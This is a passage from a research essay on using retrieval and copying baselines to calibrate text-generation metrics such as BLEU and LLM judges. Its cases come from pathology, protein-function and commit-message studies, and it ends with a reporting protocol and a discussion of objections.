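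Scoring a random output from the same source as the input, such as the same project or hospital, shows how much a metric rewards house style, and the score can be surprisingly high. *CLASP* (Khan, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that write pathology reports from microscope slides of breast tissue. For each slide, the researchers took 30 random reports from the same hospital and chose the one most like the other 29. These reports scored a BLEU-4 of 0.135, equal to the published score of a recent generator. When they chose in the same way from the 30 reports that best matched the patient's true findings, BLEU-4 was only 0.113. In this comparison, BLEU-4 rewarded matching the hospital's format more than matching the patient's disease.

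Real systems can gain this advantage because the hospital can usually be identified from the slide. A simple classifier did so for 92.4 percent of the test slides. A network trained on these data can therefore raise its BLEU by learning each hospital's report layout, without learning more pathology. Report length also affects BLEU. Khan and colleagues' basic network wrote about 109 tokens per report, compared with 149 for pathologists, and forcing it to match the length of the reports for the five most similar cases raised its validation BLEU-4 from 0.114 to 0.144.

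A constant baseline that lists the four most frequent findings in every report got a content F1 of 0.403, while the basic network got 0.432. A classifier that names the findings without writing a report got 0.499, so the network evidently had more information about the slide than it put in its reports.

Language models used as judges need a baseline as much as BLEU does. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that such judges have given high marks to constant answers. Ordinary systems can also score well above zero with poor answers. In *QProtFuse*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models describe a protein's function from its amino acid sequence. Without retrieved evidence, the models named almost none of the right biological terms, scoring 0.62 and 0.79 out of 100 on Entity-BLEU, a version of BLEU that counts only such terms. The judge still gave their descriptions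 4.26 and 5.05 out of 10. The best scores with retrieval were 6.22 and 6.68, so the useful part of the scale was about two points wide. The judge scored plausibility as well as accuracy, which may be why wrong but well-written descriptions scored so high.

Pan and colleagues didn't have the judge score copied descriptions, but their retrieval results give a hint of how copying would do. The top-ranked stored record had the right description for 16.4 percent of the test proteins, so copying it would give an exactly right answer that often.

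### Copied protein descriptions

*Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same task, did score the copies. It used a standard sequence-matching program to find the most similar protein in the training set and returned that protein's description. This is a natural baseline in biology, since proteins with similar sequences often have a common ancestor and similar functions. The program can make 100 million comparisons in a minute on one ordinary processor.

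Copying had a higher average than every fine-tuned language model in each of three comparisons, scoring 66.7 against 63.4 for the best model, 88.2 against 62.0, and 78.3 against 66.2. In the first comparison, however, the best model was ahead by less than a point on two of the four tasks, and copying had the higher average because it led by 12 points on a third. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that all current deep learning methods did worse than retrieval is therefore slightly too strong.

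The data again helped explain why retrieval won. For most of the tasks, more than half of the test proteins had the same answer as their nearest training protein, and for some the share exceeded 95 percent. The overlap scores also contributed. In one of the researchers' examples, an answer that names the wrong parts of a protein gets a ROUGE-L of 0.83 because it repeats the reference's standard opening, while a correct answer with different wording gets 0.27.

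The baseline was less robust than its averages suggest. Wu and colleagues had given each type of question its own store of records. When they merged the stores, the scores fell by 33 to 77 percent, presumably because the closest record often answered a different question about a similar protein. A study that reported only the separate stores would have judged copying very differently from one that reported only the merged store.

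### A protocol

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who wants a retrieval baseline to calibrate a generator:

1. Declare the store. State how many pairs it holds, where they came from, whether it mixes different tasks, and how the test items were kept out of it. Xiong and colleagues, for example, took the test commits out of NNGen's store.
2. Tune the retriever as carefully as the model, on the same validation data. On CodeNN, the baseline that Gros and colleagues left untuned scored 7.6, while an earlier paper's retrieval system had scored 13.7.
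3. Report several retrievers, including a plain one such as BM25 and a trained one, along with a random and a constant output. Different searches can favour different measures. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave a language model CT reports chosen by the similarity of the scans, its reports had high overlap scores but were less accurate clinically than when they chose reports by predicted disease.
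4. Score every system on the same inputs with the same program, and test the differences in pairs.
5. Have people rate the copied outputs beside the generated ones, without knowing which is which.

The fourth step matters because a hard input tends to be hard for every system. Suppose that scores for single outputs have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that two systems' scores on the same input have a correlation of 0.6. With 1,000 inputs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.1 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and 0.7 points if it uses the pairing. A lead of 1.8 points is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only in the paired analysis. Inputs from the same patient or project aren't independent, so the analysis should treat each patient or project as a unit.

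*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) is a good example of this step, although its outputs are numbers rather than text. In the study, language models predict how the training of other language models will go. On each of 125 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol saw the records of three similar training runs, and the baseline applied the average later change in those runs to the new one. On the 123 comparable questions, the baseline's error was 2.00 times the model's, with a 95 percent interval of 1.61 to 2.48. Because both systems used the same neighbours, the ratio measures what the model added to them. The same design would suit any system that retrieves text and then writes.

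The fifth step is easy to skip, as the studies of television recaps and chest X-rays did for their plain neural generators.

### Objections

A weak retriever makes the neural model look better by comparison. This is the most practical worry, because researchers who want their own system to look good have no incentive to improve the baseline. Reporting results for several retrievers helps, as does publishing the set of examples they search, so that others can try to build a stronger baseline. Even a weak baseline, such as an untuned search engine, is informative if it matches the network, because a better retriever would only make the comparison worse for the network.

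A strong retriever has the opposite problem, since it is itself a learned system and may need as much data and computing as a generator. *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (Lee, Janizek and Hong, 2026) includes one such system, in which a trained image classifier examines a scan and selects a report from the training set. It gets an F1 of 0.618 on 18 kinds of abnormality, compared with 0.393 for a plain generator and 0.628 for the paper's own generator, which answers yes or no for each abnormality before it writes.

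That retriever takes substantial work to build, but it can't write new text, so comparing a generator with it still shows how much writing new text contributes. On this measure it contributes very little, since the new generator's 95 percent interval, 0.614 to 0.640, includes the retriever's score. Most of the gain over a plain generator comes from deciding which abnormalities are present. However, the measure suits a retriever that selects reports by predicted disease, because it checks for the same 18 abnormalities and ignores their size and position, which a report copied from another patient is likely to get wrong. A trained retriever should therefore be reported alongside a simple one, not in place of it, with a note of how much training it needed.

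Test examples that repeat training examples raise the neural generator's score as well as the copying baseline's, because the network was trained on the same examples. If the finished tool won't receive such repeats, researchers should remove them from the test set or score them separately, grouped by similarity to the training examples.

When a retrieval baseline is used to remove repeats from a test set, its score on the remaining items can be misleading. After finding the overlap in the protein data, Wu and colleagues built a new test by splitting the proteins by sequence family, then moving a test protein into the training set whenever its nearest training protein had the same answer. Copying scored only 2.0 to 11.9 on Entity-BLEU in the new test. The researchers present this as a sharp decline in retrieval's performance, but the procedure had removed the items that copying could get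 exactly right. The low score confirms that the filter worked, but it does not measure how often copying would succeed on newly discovered proteins.

A harder objection is that some tasks have no suitable store. *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering* (2026) criticises simple similarity search over fixed collections because it covers only what they hold. A request to restructure a particular contract or repair a particular program may have no useful neighbour anywhere. The baseline will then score close to a random output, as it did on German news. That result is still worth one line in a table because it rules out near-copies in that store, but it can't help readers tell a good answer from a mediocre one. They need human answers or weaker generators of known quality for that. For a large language model, the natural store is its training data, which are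 usually private.

Large language models far outperform retrieval on many open-ended tasks, which may weaken the case for a baseline from the 2010s, but their lead depends on the data. *An Empirical Study on Commit Message Generation using LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which still includes NNGen in its comparison, found that the best language models clearly beat the best earlier system on one newer collection, matched it on another, and lost to it on the older one, possibly because of poor reference messages there.

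In specialised fields, neural generators can lose their lead over copying. On the protein test designed to defeat copying, GPT-4.1 scored 0.2 or less on Entity-BLEU when given only worked examples, which was lower than the copied descriptions scored. With retrieved evidence about similar proteins, it scored between 20.9 and 46.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model from 2026, also scored under 1 without retrieval in Pan and colleagues' tests. Results were mixed for forecasts of training runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol had no similar runs to consult, the copying baseline did better than the model on pretraining, with a skill score of 0.722 against 0.666, but much worse on fine-tuning, with 0.297 against 0.677.

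A retrieval baseline is still useful for testing an evaluation measure when language models are clearly ahead. Raters scored a language model's commit messages above NNGen's copied ones by a much wider margin than the BLEU scores suggested, and only a comparison with copied messages could have revealed that difference.
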